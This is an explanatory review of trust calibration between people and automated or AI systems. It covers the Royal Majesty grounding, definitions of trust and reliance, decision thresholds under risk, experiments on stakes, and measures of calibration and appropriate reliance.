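# Trust calibration in human-AI teams under uncertainty, risk and vulnerability

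## What trust is and how it leads to reliance

Trust calibration means matching one team member's trust in another to what the other can do. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where it first concerned autopilots, plant controllers and warning systems. Researchers now apply it to teams in which one member is an AI system. Much of their vocabulary goes back to a review, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See brought together research from psychology, sociology and management on trust between people, and examined how far it applies to machines. They opened with examples of people who relied on automation after it failed and people who rejected automation that would have helped them.

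On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The officers on watch thought the ship was about 17 miles away from there. Nobody was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See write that the ship was off course for 24 hours, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) gives a figure of more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage up to the grounding.

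About 52 minutes out of port, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated position from speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed the codes "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change and kept steering by the wrong positions. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS unit, so the plots always agreed with the electronic map. Loran-C, a separate radio system, would have given them the true position, but the NTSB found that nobody was deliberately checking it against the GPS. On the last evening the lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer did nothing. He had also falsely told the master that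 he had seen a buoy. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

Shoshana Zuboff's fieldwork in paper mills, published in 1988 as *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, shows the opposite case. Some operators, who had run the plant by their senses, rejected the new automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit. One operator, whom Lee and See quote, used to judge a boiler by its sound and a furnace by the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from both. *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a review of the book, describes a "crisis of trust" among the pulp-mill workers, who were unsure what the symbols on their screens meant and used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked. Merle Rubin's review in The Christian Science Monitor, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, adds that some workers ended up dependent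 on a machine they did not trust, while others came to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed on the screen.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) named two failures of reliance. Misuse means relying on automation when one should not, often because some assumption behind it no longer holds. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped. Both terms describe behavior, whatever its cause. In the Royal Majesty case, the NTSB put the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first in its statement of probable cause, but it also listed poor training, a poorly designed bridge system and the second officer's inaction. The officers had counted on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS antenna cable failed, both positions were calculated from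 the same speed and compass inputs, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The role of trust in the officers' behavior is an inference. Their testimony suggested that they thought the GPS better than their other instruments, and the NTSB concluded that they "may have believed" three and a half years of reliable service made a second source unnecessary. That is plausible, but the alarm's poor design also contributed to this best-known example of misplaced trust.

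### Lee and See's definition

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve ..." when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable.

The agent can be a person or a piece of automation, so long as it acts on the world for someone. The main rival to Lee and See's definition comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which uses the example of a farmer to show that people can take risks without trusting. A farmer who plants a field takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party.

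The goal belongs to the person who trusts, so trust arises only when that person depends on the agent for something. Trust is therefore always trust to do something in particular, and Mayer and colleagues complete the question "Do you trust them?" with "trust them to do what?" A manager may trust an analyst with any technical problem but not with the first call to an important customer.

Uncertainty means that the person cannot know beforehand whether the agent will do what is expected of it. According to Lee and See, trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand completely, and it replaces supervision when watching is impractical. Trust requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who reliably punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict his reaction, but they do not trust him with bad news, so they keep it to themselves.

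Vulnerability means having something to lose. Without it, behaviour can look like trust without being trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because she sees little risk, knowing that a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Experiments can address the separate question of how much uncertainty and potential loss it takes before trust affects a decision.

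### From belief to reliance

Lee and See call trust an attitude, drawing on a sequence that the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein used to model behaviour in general. The sequence starts with beliefs, which are the information a person has from experience or from others. An attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs that includes feeling. It inclines the person towards an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is the attitude and reliance, the act of leaving a task or judgment to another, is the behaviour.

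A driver believes that her navigation system has found quick routes before and that it uses live traffic data, so she trusts it to get her to work on time. She forms the intention to follow its advice, and at the next exit she turns off. But she could trust the system just as much and still not rely on it. In her home town, she might stay on her usual road because she thinks she knows the streets better than any machine. In heavy traffic, she might not form the intention to use the system because setting up the route would take more effort than it could save. Or she might intend to use it but reach the junction before she has typed in the address. In Lee and See's full model, trust combines with self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the system to form the intention. Shortage of time and errors in setting up the system then affect whether the person carries it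 out.

The experiments that Lee and See review strongly support self-confidence, a person's estimate of how well they would do the task themselves, as a factor in reliance. In a 1994 study by Lee and Neville Moray, operators with high self-confidence and low trust in an automatic controller tended to use manual control, while operators with low self-confidence tended to use the controller. Self-confidence can be very inaccurate. Liu, Fuld and Wickens found in 1993 that people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

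It is less clear that self-confidence affects only the decision to rely, and not trust itself. Kantowitz and colleagues studied a vehicle navigation aid and found that its errors lowered both reliance and trust more among drivers in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. One explanation is that self-confidence affects trust directly. Another is that drivers who know the streets notice bad routes sooner and so are aware of more errors. In Lee and Moray's analysis, however, trust in a controller was independent of self-confidence, which supports treating the two as separate.

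People can also rely on a system without trusting it. Some of the mill workers Zuboff studied relied all day on a computer they did not trust, presumably because they had no other way to do their work.

### Trust as willingness, and the attempt to join the two

Mayer and colleagues defined trust between people in organisations as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", and their definition became the standard one in that field. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, and it holds whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. A supervisor who is willing to let an employee handle a major account trusts the employee. Actually handing over the account is a further step, which Mayer and colleagues call "risk taking in relationship". In their model, the supervisor takes this step if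 her trust is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which Lee and See classify as an intention. Lee and See object to this definition on practical grounds. Workload and self-confidence also shape intentions, so a researcher who equates trust with intention will attribute some of their effects to trust. The objection is sound, but the two views are closer than the labels suggest. Both separate trust from the act of relying, and Mayer and colleagues at one point call the willingness an attitude. A bigger difference is that Mayer and colleagues require the trusted party to appear to act with a will of its own. Lee and See drop this requirement. In their view, automation has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers.

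In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) propose a way to keep both definitions of trust, as an attitude and as an intention. People may say they trust a navigation system but still take their usual road. The researchers call the attitude people express in words perceived trustworthiness, and reserve the word trust for the intention they express by acting. They link the two through the person's comparison of what she expects to gain or lose with the AI and without it. They call the expected gains and losses without the AI perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues had already compared trust with risk, but did not specify a common scale. *Trust Us* provides one by treating both sides of the comparison as probabilities of better and worse outcomes for the same goal, such as arriving early or late.

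Their model helps explain an easily overlooked error, in which people judge a system accurately but wrongly rely on it because they underrate the alternative. Suppose a driver's usual motorway will most likely get her to work slightly early, while an outdated navigation system proposes local roads that may make her early or late. She should stay on the motorway. But she may follow the system, even if she judges it quite accurately, because she has too little confidence in her own sense of the traffic. The model stays simple by grouping self-confidence, workload and effort under "perceived risk". This is enough to predict a choice but less useful to a designer who wants to change one, since a tired operator needs different help from one who lacks confidence.

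### What a measurement of trust measures

What counts as evidence of trust depends on how trust is defined. A questionnaire item such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures the attitude. Usage records measure behaviour, and the experimenter can infer the intention behind it only after controlling for workload, set-up errors and similar factors. Questionnaires themselves mix attitudes with beliefs, as Wisniewski and colleagues point out. Agreeing with "The algorithm helps me achieve my goals" expresses an attitude, while agreeing with "I understand what the algorithm should do" expresses a belief that may or may not influence that attitude.

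Mayer and colleagues called for separate measures of how a person sees the other party, how willing the person is to be vulnerable, and what the person then does. They proposed measuring willingness by survey and risk taking by actual behaviour, with close monitoring of the other party counted as a sign of less risk taking. Much of the later work has been less careful. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies research review that adopts Lee and See's definition, notes that many studies of system performance simply treat trust as reliance, or as compliance with the other agent's advice.

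Inferring trust from reliance can reverse a finding. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet they were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. A researcher with only the usage data would have reported greater trust in the human aids, the opposite of what the questionnaires suggested. Similarly, counting hours at the screen in the paper mills would have made distrustful workers appear to trust the system.

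### Trustworthiness, and what makes a team

A person's trust in another party is distinct from that party's trustworthiness, which is what it can and will do on the task, whatever anyone thinks of it. Lee and See equate trustworthiness with the true capability of the automation. Mayer and colleagues, writing about people, divide it into ability, integrity and benevolence. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS unit's trustworthiness collapsed within about an hour of sailing, when a cable came loose. The officers' trust had grown over years of good service, and nothing they noticed that day gave them a reason to revise it. Calibration, the match between trust and trustworthiness, therefore went from good to very bad that afternoon without any change in the officers. The Sandia term "perceived trustworthiness" can be confusing because it refers to the trusting person's opinion and so belongs with trust.

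A GPS receiver is a tool because it has one narrow function, set by its designer, and a person uses the result. The National Academies committee reserves the word "team" for groups whose members have a high degree of autonomy and do not fully control one another, so they have to coordinate by interacting. Their goals can also diverge and need negotiating. People may then distrust an AI partner that performs well, because it acts on information they do not have and seems to be pursuing a different goal. Trust between human teammates is also mutual, and each is aware of the other's trust. In 2004 Lee and See found no such symmetry between people and machines. They cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. In one condition they could hand it to an automatic controller, and in the other to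 what they believed was a fellow operator, though the same controller did the work in both. Participants' willingness to hand over the pump depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others, but only when they believed the operator was human. An AI that estimates a person's reliability and acts on that estimate would restore part of the symmetry, and either party's trust in the other could then be wrong.

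## When uncertainty and stakes make trust matter

Trust matters little when fixed rules determine what each party will do, or when a person can easily check the result. Lee and See draw this point from research on organisations. In a hierarchy with set procedures, stable routines remove much of the uncertainty about how other people will behave. They also cite a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents in which the Americans were more trusting of people in general. One explanation is that people in Japan do more business within long-term commitments, which reduce uncertainty and so the need for trust.

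Users of complex automation do not fully understand it, often cannot watch it all the time, and eventually face a situation that the procedures do not cover. Lee and See argue that people then rely on trust, because they have to act on a general expectation of what the system can do and have no time to evaluate every option.

The Royal Majesty case shows that routine work can turn into a situation where trust matters without anyone noticing. The officers followed a set procedure of plotting the ship's position every hour, but this gave no protection because the positions came from the same GPS they were checking. Rules reduce the need for trust only if they include an independent check.

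Supervision can also fail when someone is nominally doing it. Lee and See cite a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone in which people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all its failures. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who were given other tasks alongside a highly reliable system became worse at detecting its failures. Later experiments with experienced pilots and infrequent faults gave the same result.

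The problem grows when one person oversees several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little direction. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a synthesis of research from several fields, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) point out that one agent's output often becomes another's input. An early error can then spread through the work, and the supervisor may struggle to detect it or tell which agent made it. Checking only the final output may not be enough, but checking every step could take as long as doing the work.

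### A rule for relying

How much trust is enough depends on what the person stands to gain or lose. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system a technical question. If she uses the answer and it is right, she gains G. If it is wrong, she loses L. If she ignores it, she does the work herself, gets it right and neither gains nor loses. Call the AI's chance of being right p. On average, using the answer brings her

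p × G − (1 − p) × L.

This is greater than zero when p is greater than L/(G + L), so that fraction is her threshold for relying.

Suppose a right answer saves her one hour. A wrong answer loses her one hour in a draft that a colleague will review, nine hours in a report to a client, and 99 hours in the settings of a live system. The table shows the consequences in each case, including the average time she saves or loses by relying on an AI that is right 95% of the time.

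| Loss from a wrong answer | Threshold for relying | Average result with a 95% reliable AI | Most that a five-point error in trust can cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.50 | gain of 0.9 hours | 0.1 hours |
| 9 hours | 0.90 | gain of 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| 99 hours | 0.99 | loss of 4 hours | 5 hours |

The engineer can have the same accurate level of trust in the AI in all three cases, even though she should use its answer in the draft and the client report but not in the live system. A designer who sees her reject it there should not conclude that she trusts the AI too little.

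An error in her trust matters only if it puts her on the wrong side of the threshold, which is 0.90 for the client report. If the AI is right 60% of the time and she thinks it is right 65% of the time, she ignores it either way and loses nothing. If it is right 87% of the time and she thinks 92%, she relies on it and loses 0.3 hours per question on average. A small error therefore matters only when the AI's true reliability is near the threshold. If it is very close, though, the two options are worth almost the same and she loses little by choosing wrong. The loss from a five-point error is largest when the AI's true reliability is just under five points from the threshold, and that loss rises with the stakes, as the last column shows.

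She may also be able to check the answer. Suppose a check takes 12 minutes (0.2 hours) and finds every error. With a 95% reliable AI, checking leaves her an average gain of 0.75 hours, however serious a wrong answer would have been. That is worse than relying on the AI without checking for the draft, but better for the client report, and it makes the AI usable for the live system. If the check takes a full hour, it uses up everything she could gain. Supervision is then impractical and she has to decide on trust alone, which is the condition Lee and See describe.

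The rule treats trust as a probability and assumes that the engineer cares only about average results. Lee and See accept such calculations as a guide to how much trust is warranted, but doubt that people come to trust this way, since experts seldom consciously compare all their options.

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) uses similar reasoning to define when a situation calls for trust. The person must have one option whose outcome depends on the partner and another whose outcome does not. Relying on the partner must be the best option if the partner succeeds and the worst if it fails. The person must also believe that the partner is likely enough to succeed. The paper leaves "likely enough" as an unspecified constant, and the threshold L/(G + L) gives it a value.

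They tested these conditions on 128 people, who read short stories about investing, hiring or finding a way out of a building. When a story met the conditions, participants agreed in 93% of their answers that the choice in it showed trust. When a story did not, they agreed in only 66% of their answers that trust was absent. Participants tended to invent their own reasons when a story was unlike any social situation they knew.

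### Comparing the partner with oneself

So far we have assumed that the engineer makes no mistakes. If she is right only with probability q, and her mistakes do as much harm as the AI's, her threshold for relying on the AI falls to q × L/(G + L). At 90% accuracy, she should rely on the AI for the client report if it is right more than 81% of the time, and for the live system if it is right more than 89.1% of the time. The larger the possible loss, the closer the threshold comes to her own accuracy. If using the AI saves no work, the stakes no longer affect her choice, and she should rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

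This is why self-confidence can keep people from relying on an AI they trust. Suppose the engineer is right 80% of the time but believes she is right 95% of the time, and she correctly judges that the AI is right 90% of the time. For the live system she will do the work herself, and she will lose 10.8 more hours per question on average than if she had relied on the AI. This is disuse, even though her trust in the AI is perfectly calibrated. According to Ahmed and colleagues, people commonly make poor decisions about what to hand over to an AI because they do not know the limits of their own knowledge.

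Lee and See report a 1996 comparison by Victor Riley that fits this pattern. Students were more self-confident than pilots and less inclined to give tasks to automation. However, the students also tended to distrust the automation, and the results may reflect the pilots' greater familiarity with it, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from self-confidence.

A person can also have too little confidence in both the system and themselves. In a 1999 driving study by Lee, Gore and Campbell, drivers who had low trust in automated hazard signs and low confidence in themselves were in a double bind, and their workload rose. Unlike the engineer, who could wait until a colleague was free, a driver has to act on one uncertain judgment or the other.

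### What the person is uncertain about

A partner might fail for several reasons, which a single probability does not distinguish. Wagner and colleagues use the trust fall, a game in which one person leans back and another is supposed to catch her. The catcher may be too weak, which is uncertainty about his ability, or he may be strong enough but not care to catch her, which is uncertainty about his aims. Whether she would land on grass or broken glass affects how much she would lose if he failed, and so her threshold for trusting him, but not his chance of catching her.

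The task itself can also be unpredictable. In the commuting example from Wisniewski and colleagues, the local roads that the outdated system proposes are clear at that moment but may be jammed by the time the driver gets there. A better system could forecast some of this traffic, so part of the uncertainty is about the system's ability. The rest is uncertainty about the task, because it comes from events that no system could predict, such as a future accident. This uncertainty limits the driver's judgment as much as the system's, so it gives her no reason to prefer her own route.

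Uncertainty about ability shrinks as the driver uses the system and sees how often it is right. Uncertainty about aims is harder to reduce this way, because a partner with aims of its own may behave well until it can gain by failing her. Its good record on small matters is then weak evidence of how it will behave on large ones. People seem to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Lee and See cite a 2001 study in which Bisantz and Seong found that failures caused by sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures.

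### Actual and perceived risk

People act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk in the size or likelihood of the loss. (Wisniewski and colleagues use the term more narrowly.) Wagner and colleagues calculate risk as the possible loss multiplied by the chance that the partner will fail, and add that people compare this with their own tolerance for that kind of risk. For example, someone who gambles freely with money may be very cautious about injury.

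If the engineer thinks she will lose one hour to a wrong answer in the client report when she will really lose nine, she will use a threshold of 0.5 instead of the 0.9 she needs. She will then rely on an AI that she correctly believes to be right 70% of the time, and lose two hours per question on average. More accurate information about the AI would not help her, because her mistake is about the consequences of a wrong answer.

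Experiments on trust between people suggest that they focus more on the stakes than on the odds. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2014) used the trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand money to another, who can share the proceeds or keep them. The first players concentrated on what they themselves might win or lose. They gave too little weight to how strongly the other player was tempted to keep the money, although this affects the chance of getting any back. *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2017) found that the odds had more influence when people received them as precise probabilities. Both papers concern human partners, so they are only indirect evidence about trust in AI.

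### Does trust guide behaviour more when the stakes are high?

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested whether trust affects behaviour only when there is some risk. Eighty-eight people, half in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group, worked on a flight task while an alarm system sent them signals about a second task. Everyone used the alarm system at both 90% and 60% reliability. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. The researchers looked separately at compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and at reliance in the narrow sense of carrying on when the alarm stays silent.

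The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Trust ratings helped explain the effects of false alarms, but only in the high-risk group, and did not explain the effect of misses. In a dissertation on the experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) argues that trust matters when operators face an obvious choice and recognise the risk of not depending on the system. An alarm presents such a choice, while silence is easy to overlook.

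This supports Lee and See's view that vulnerability is part of what makes trust matter, though the evidence is thin. Each of the four combinations of risk group and error type had only about 22 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust in the low-risk group.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports similar results from two online experiments in which people had to find their way out of two virtual mazes, with or without a guide robot. In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a bonus of one dollar per maze, which began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the second, 129 people had to imagine an emergency in which they would "survive" only if they got out in time. Before seeing the robot perform, 84.9% of participants chose to use it in the bonus version and 69.8% in the emergency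 version. Many in the emergency version wrote that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

The robot then led some of them on a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit. The share who said they trusted it fell by 53% in both versions. But after it failed, 42 of 60 people in the bonus version chose it again for the second maze, compared with 31 of 60 in the emergency version. Reported trust correlated with choosing the robot in the second maze at 0.42 in the bonus version and 0.75 in the emergency version. When little was at stake, people had reasons other than trust for their choice. Of the 20 who followed the failed robot without saying they trusted it, 12 were just curious.

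People seem to have been more careful about the imaginary loss in the emergency than about losing a bonus of real money, which fits the idea that perceived risk drives behaviour. But the two versions also differed in other ways. In the emergency, the robot had waving arms and signs, and a countdown ran in the middle of the screen.

### Do people become more careful?

The same research group then staged a fire in a real building, with a very different result. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led 42 volunteers one at a time to a conference room. With some, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. With others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While each volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the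 hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. Outside the door, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had entered through.

Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had not. Some followed it when it pointed them to a dark room blocked by furniture, according to Georgia Tech. The researchers had expected the earlier failures to discourage people from following the robot.

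The experiment cannot show that danger makes people trust machines blindly, because it had no comparison group that faced the same choice without smoke. Several volunteers explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, so their perceived risk may have been low. Many had not noticed the exit sign and, as far as they knew, had no alternative to the robot. Under Wagner and colleagues' conditions for trust, such people were not making a decision about trust. Although 81% of the volunteers said that following the robot meant they trusted it, Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred this afterwards from what they had done. Volunteers may also have followed the robot because stress narrowed their attention to the most obvious route, or because they saw it as an authority.

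*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) directly compared decisions made with AI advice under low and high stakes. Fifty-two people judged whether invented creatures in 40 pictures had a bone disease, first alone and then again with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of the pictures. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, and they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%.

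With the AI's help, people in the raised-stakes group took longer over each decision but were no more accurate. They were also wrong more often on the pictures where the AI was wrong. When they had been right on their own and the AI then disagreed, the typical participant kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated their trust in the AI about the same.

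In the low-stakes group, people who thought for longer were more likely to stick to their own correct answer. The estimates suggest that this benefit disappeared in the raised-stakes group, but that extra time did no clear harm. Johnson draws the stronger conclusion that, under raised stakes, people who thought for longer relied more on wrong advice. It is also unclear how differently the two groups saw the stakes, since the typical participant in both gave the task the highest possible rating for importance.

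Participants in the study had no safe option. They had to give a diagnosis for every picture, and a correct one was worth the same whether it came from them or from the AI. Higher stakes were therefore a reason to think harder about whose diagnosis was right, but not to favour either side. Participants did try harder, but the pictures were difficult and the extra effort did not help them tell good advice from bad.

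Higher stakes had a more useful effect in a quiz where people could decline to answer and the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones cut requests for this advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. So people often become more cautious or slower when more is at stake. Caution can keep them from consulting an AI that gives bad advice, but participants in Johnson's experiment had to judge the advice case by case, and taking more care did not make them better at judging it.

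## Measuring how well trust matches capability

Lee and See use a graph to show when trust is appropriate. The horizontal axis shows what the automation can do, and the vertical axis shows how much a person trusts it. Calibration is perfect along the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent undertrust, which may lead to disuse.

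Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if a person's trust barely changes when a system becomes far more or less capable. People seem to differ in resolution. In several studies that Lee and See cite, some participants' trust changed a lot with the automation's capability, while others' changed little.

Specificity is how closely trust follows particular parts of a system or particular moments. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to fly an approach. With low functional specificity, he would trust every part of the system equally. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes, including those in the situation that affect what the system can do. The trust of the Royal Majesty's officers had low temporal specificity, since it stayed the same after the antenna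 cable came loose.

### An AI that is right 87% of the time

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of routine cases, which make up 80% of the work, and on 55% of rare cases, which make up the other 20%. Overall it is right 87% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55). A user who trusts it at 87% on every case overtrusts it by 32 points on rare cases and undertrusts it by 8 points on routine ones. A researcher who compared only her average trust with the AI's average accuracy would miss both errors, because the two averages are equal.

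One way to expose this is to treat her trust as a forecast that the AI will be right, and to mark it with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. For each case, the score takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and squares it. The average over all cases is the score, and lower is better. If the AI is right with probability p and the user trusts it at t, her expected score is

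p × (1 − p) + (t − p)².

Nobody can avoid the first part without knowing more about each case. The second part is the user's own error. The table compares her with two other users.

| User | Trust on routine cases | Trust on rare cases | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the AI equally throughout | 87% | 87% | 0.1131 |
| Tells the cases apart | 95% | 55% | 0.0875 |
| Tells the cases apart but trusts four points too much | 99% | 59% | 0.0891 |

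The third user makes much better forecasts than the first, even though only the third is miscalibrated on average. Rare cases make up only a fifth of the work but account for four-fifths of the gap between the first user and the second.

This gap can lead to either disuse or misuse of the AI, depending on how much time a wrong answer wastes. Suppose a right answer saves the first user one hour and a wrong answer wastes nine, so she should rely on the AI only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. At 87% trust, she never uses it and misses out on an average of 0.4 hours per question that she could have saved by using it for routine cases. If a wrong answer wastes only four hours, her threshold falls to 80%, and at the same 87% trust she uses the AI for everything. She then saves an average of 0.35 hours per question, but would have saved 0.60 by not using it for the rare cases.

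In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a language model's answer to a question, with its explanation, and estimate the probability that the answer was right. They measured calibration by grouping the estimates into bands and comparing the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. They measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect judge scores 1, and someone who guesses or trusts every answer equally scores 0.5.

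Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for three models, only slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same task. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of this overestimate may differ in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got only about half of them right.

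### Questionnaires

Few researchers measure trust as a probability. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers published between 2012 and 2022. In about 40% of them, researchers compared a system's capability with participants' reports of their trust, usually from a questionnaire. About 26% measured behaviour, and 20% combined the two. In a typical questionnaire study, the experimenter sets a system's reliability at 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% and checks whether trust ratings rise and fall with it.

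Good questionnaires capture trust as an attitude. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale on a range of AI applications and found it valid and reliable. They also developed a three-item version for studies that need frequent ratings. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, scores on both versions changed when the researchers changed a system's trustworthiness, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

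Trust ratings are hard to match to capability because a rating of five out of seven does not correspond to any particular share of right answers. Ratings can show that trust moves in the right direction, but not that it is at the right level. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts a flawless system slightly more than one that almost never fails, but trusts both far too little. A single rating of the whole system also does not show whether the user distinguishes routine cases from rare ones. A third of the user studies in the review measured trust only once.

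A high trust score does not necessarily mean overtrust. In a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs further research.

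Trust ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on trust scales followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the scores explained only 18% of the variation. Some people who doubted the AI consulted the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI systems' competence and trusted human experts more, but relied more on the AI because it was socially easier to approach.

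### Following and rejecting advice

To study decisions, researchers observe what people do. The simplest measures are how often people follow wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they reject right advice (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 13 reported the rate of overreliance and eight reported the rate of underreliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which does not show how people reached them.

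The rate at which people follow right advice needs to be kept separate from the rate at which they override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved a combined score of appropriate reliance and raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, although the combined score could be read that way.

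Both rates can also count agreement as reliance. If a person and an AI independently reach the same wrong answer, the person appears to have followed bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 recording the person's answer before and after the advice. The table follows the comparison in Raees and Papangelis.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Judged by advice and final answer | Judged by first and final answers |
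|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
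| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |

Two measures come from the first four rows. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Johnson used RSR in the experiment on raised stakes.

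RAIR and RSR are most informative together. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in a random 70% of disagreements will have an RAIR of about 0.7 and an RSR of about 0.3, and someone who switches in a random 20% will have about 0.2 and 0.8. Both pairs sum to about 1, so a person is telling good advice from bad only if her scores add up to more than 1. A rise in one score alone may just mean that she has become more or less willing to switch.

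These measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that such cases do not reveal reliance. But errors that the person and the AI share can be the most dangerous, as they were on the Royal Majesty. The measures also require people to answer before they see the advice, so they don't work for a person who asks an AI because she has no idea of the answer. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis required a first answer, and 20 mainly used participants without expertise in the task.

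### Separating how much from when

A high rate of following wrong advice can lead researchers to the wrong remedy. Suppose a person is right on 80% of cases and uses an AI that is right on 87%. She cannot tell routine cases from rare ones, so she always follows it. This is sensible because she does better than she would alone, but all her mistakes count as overreliance. Persuading her to reject some of the advice would make her do worse if she chose the cases at random.

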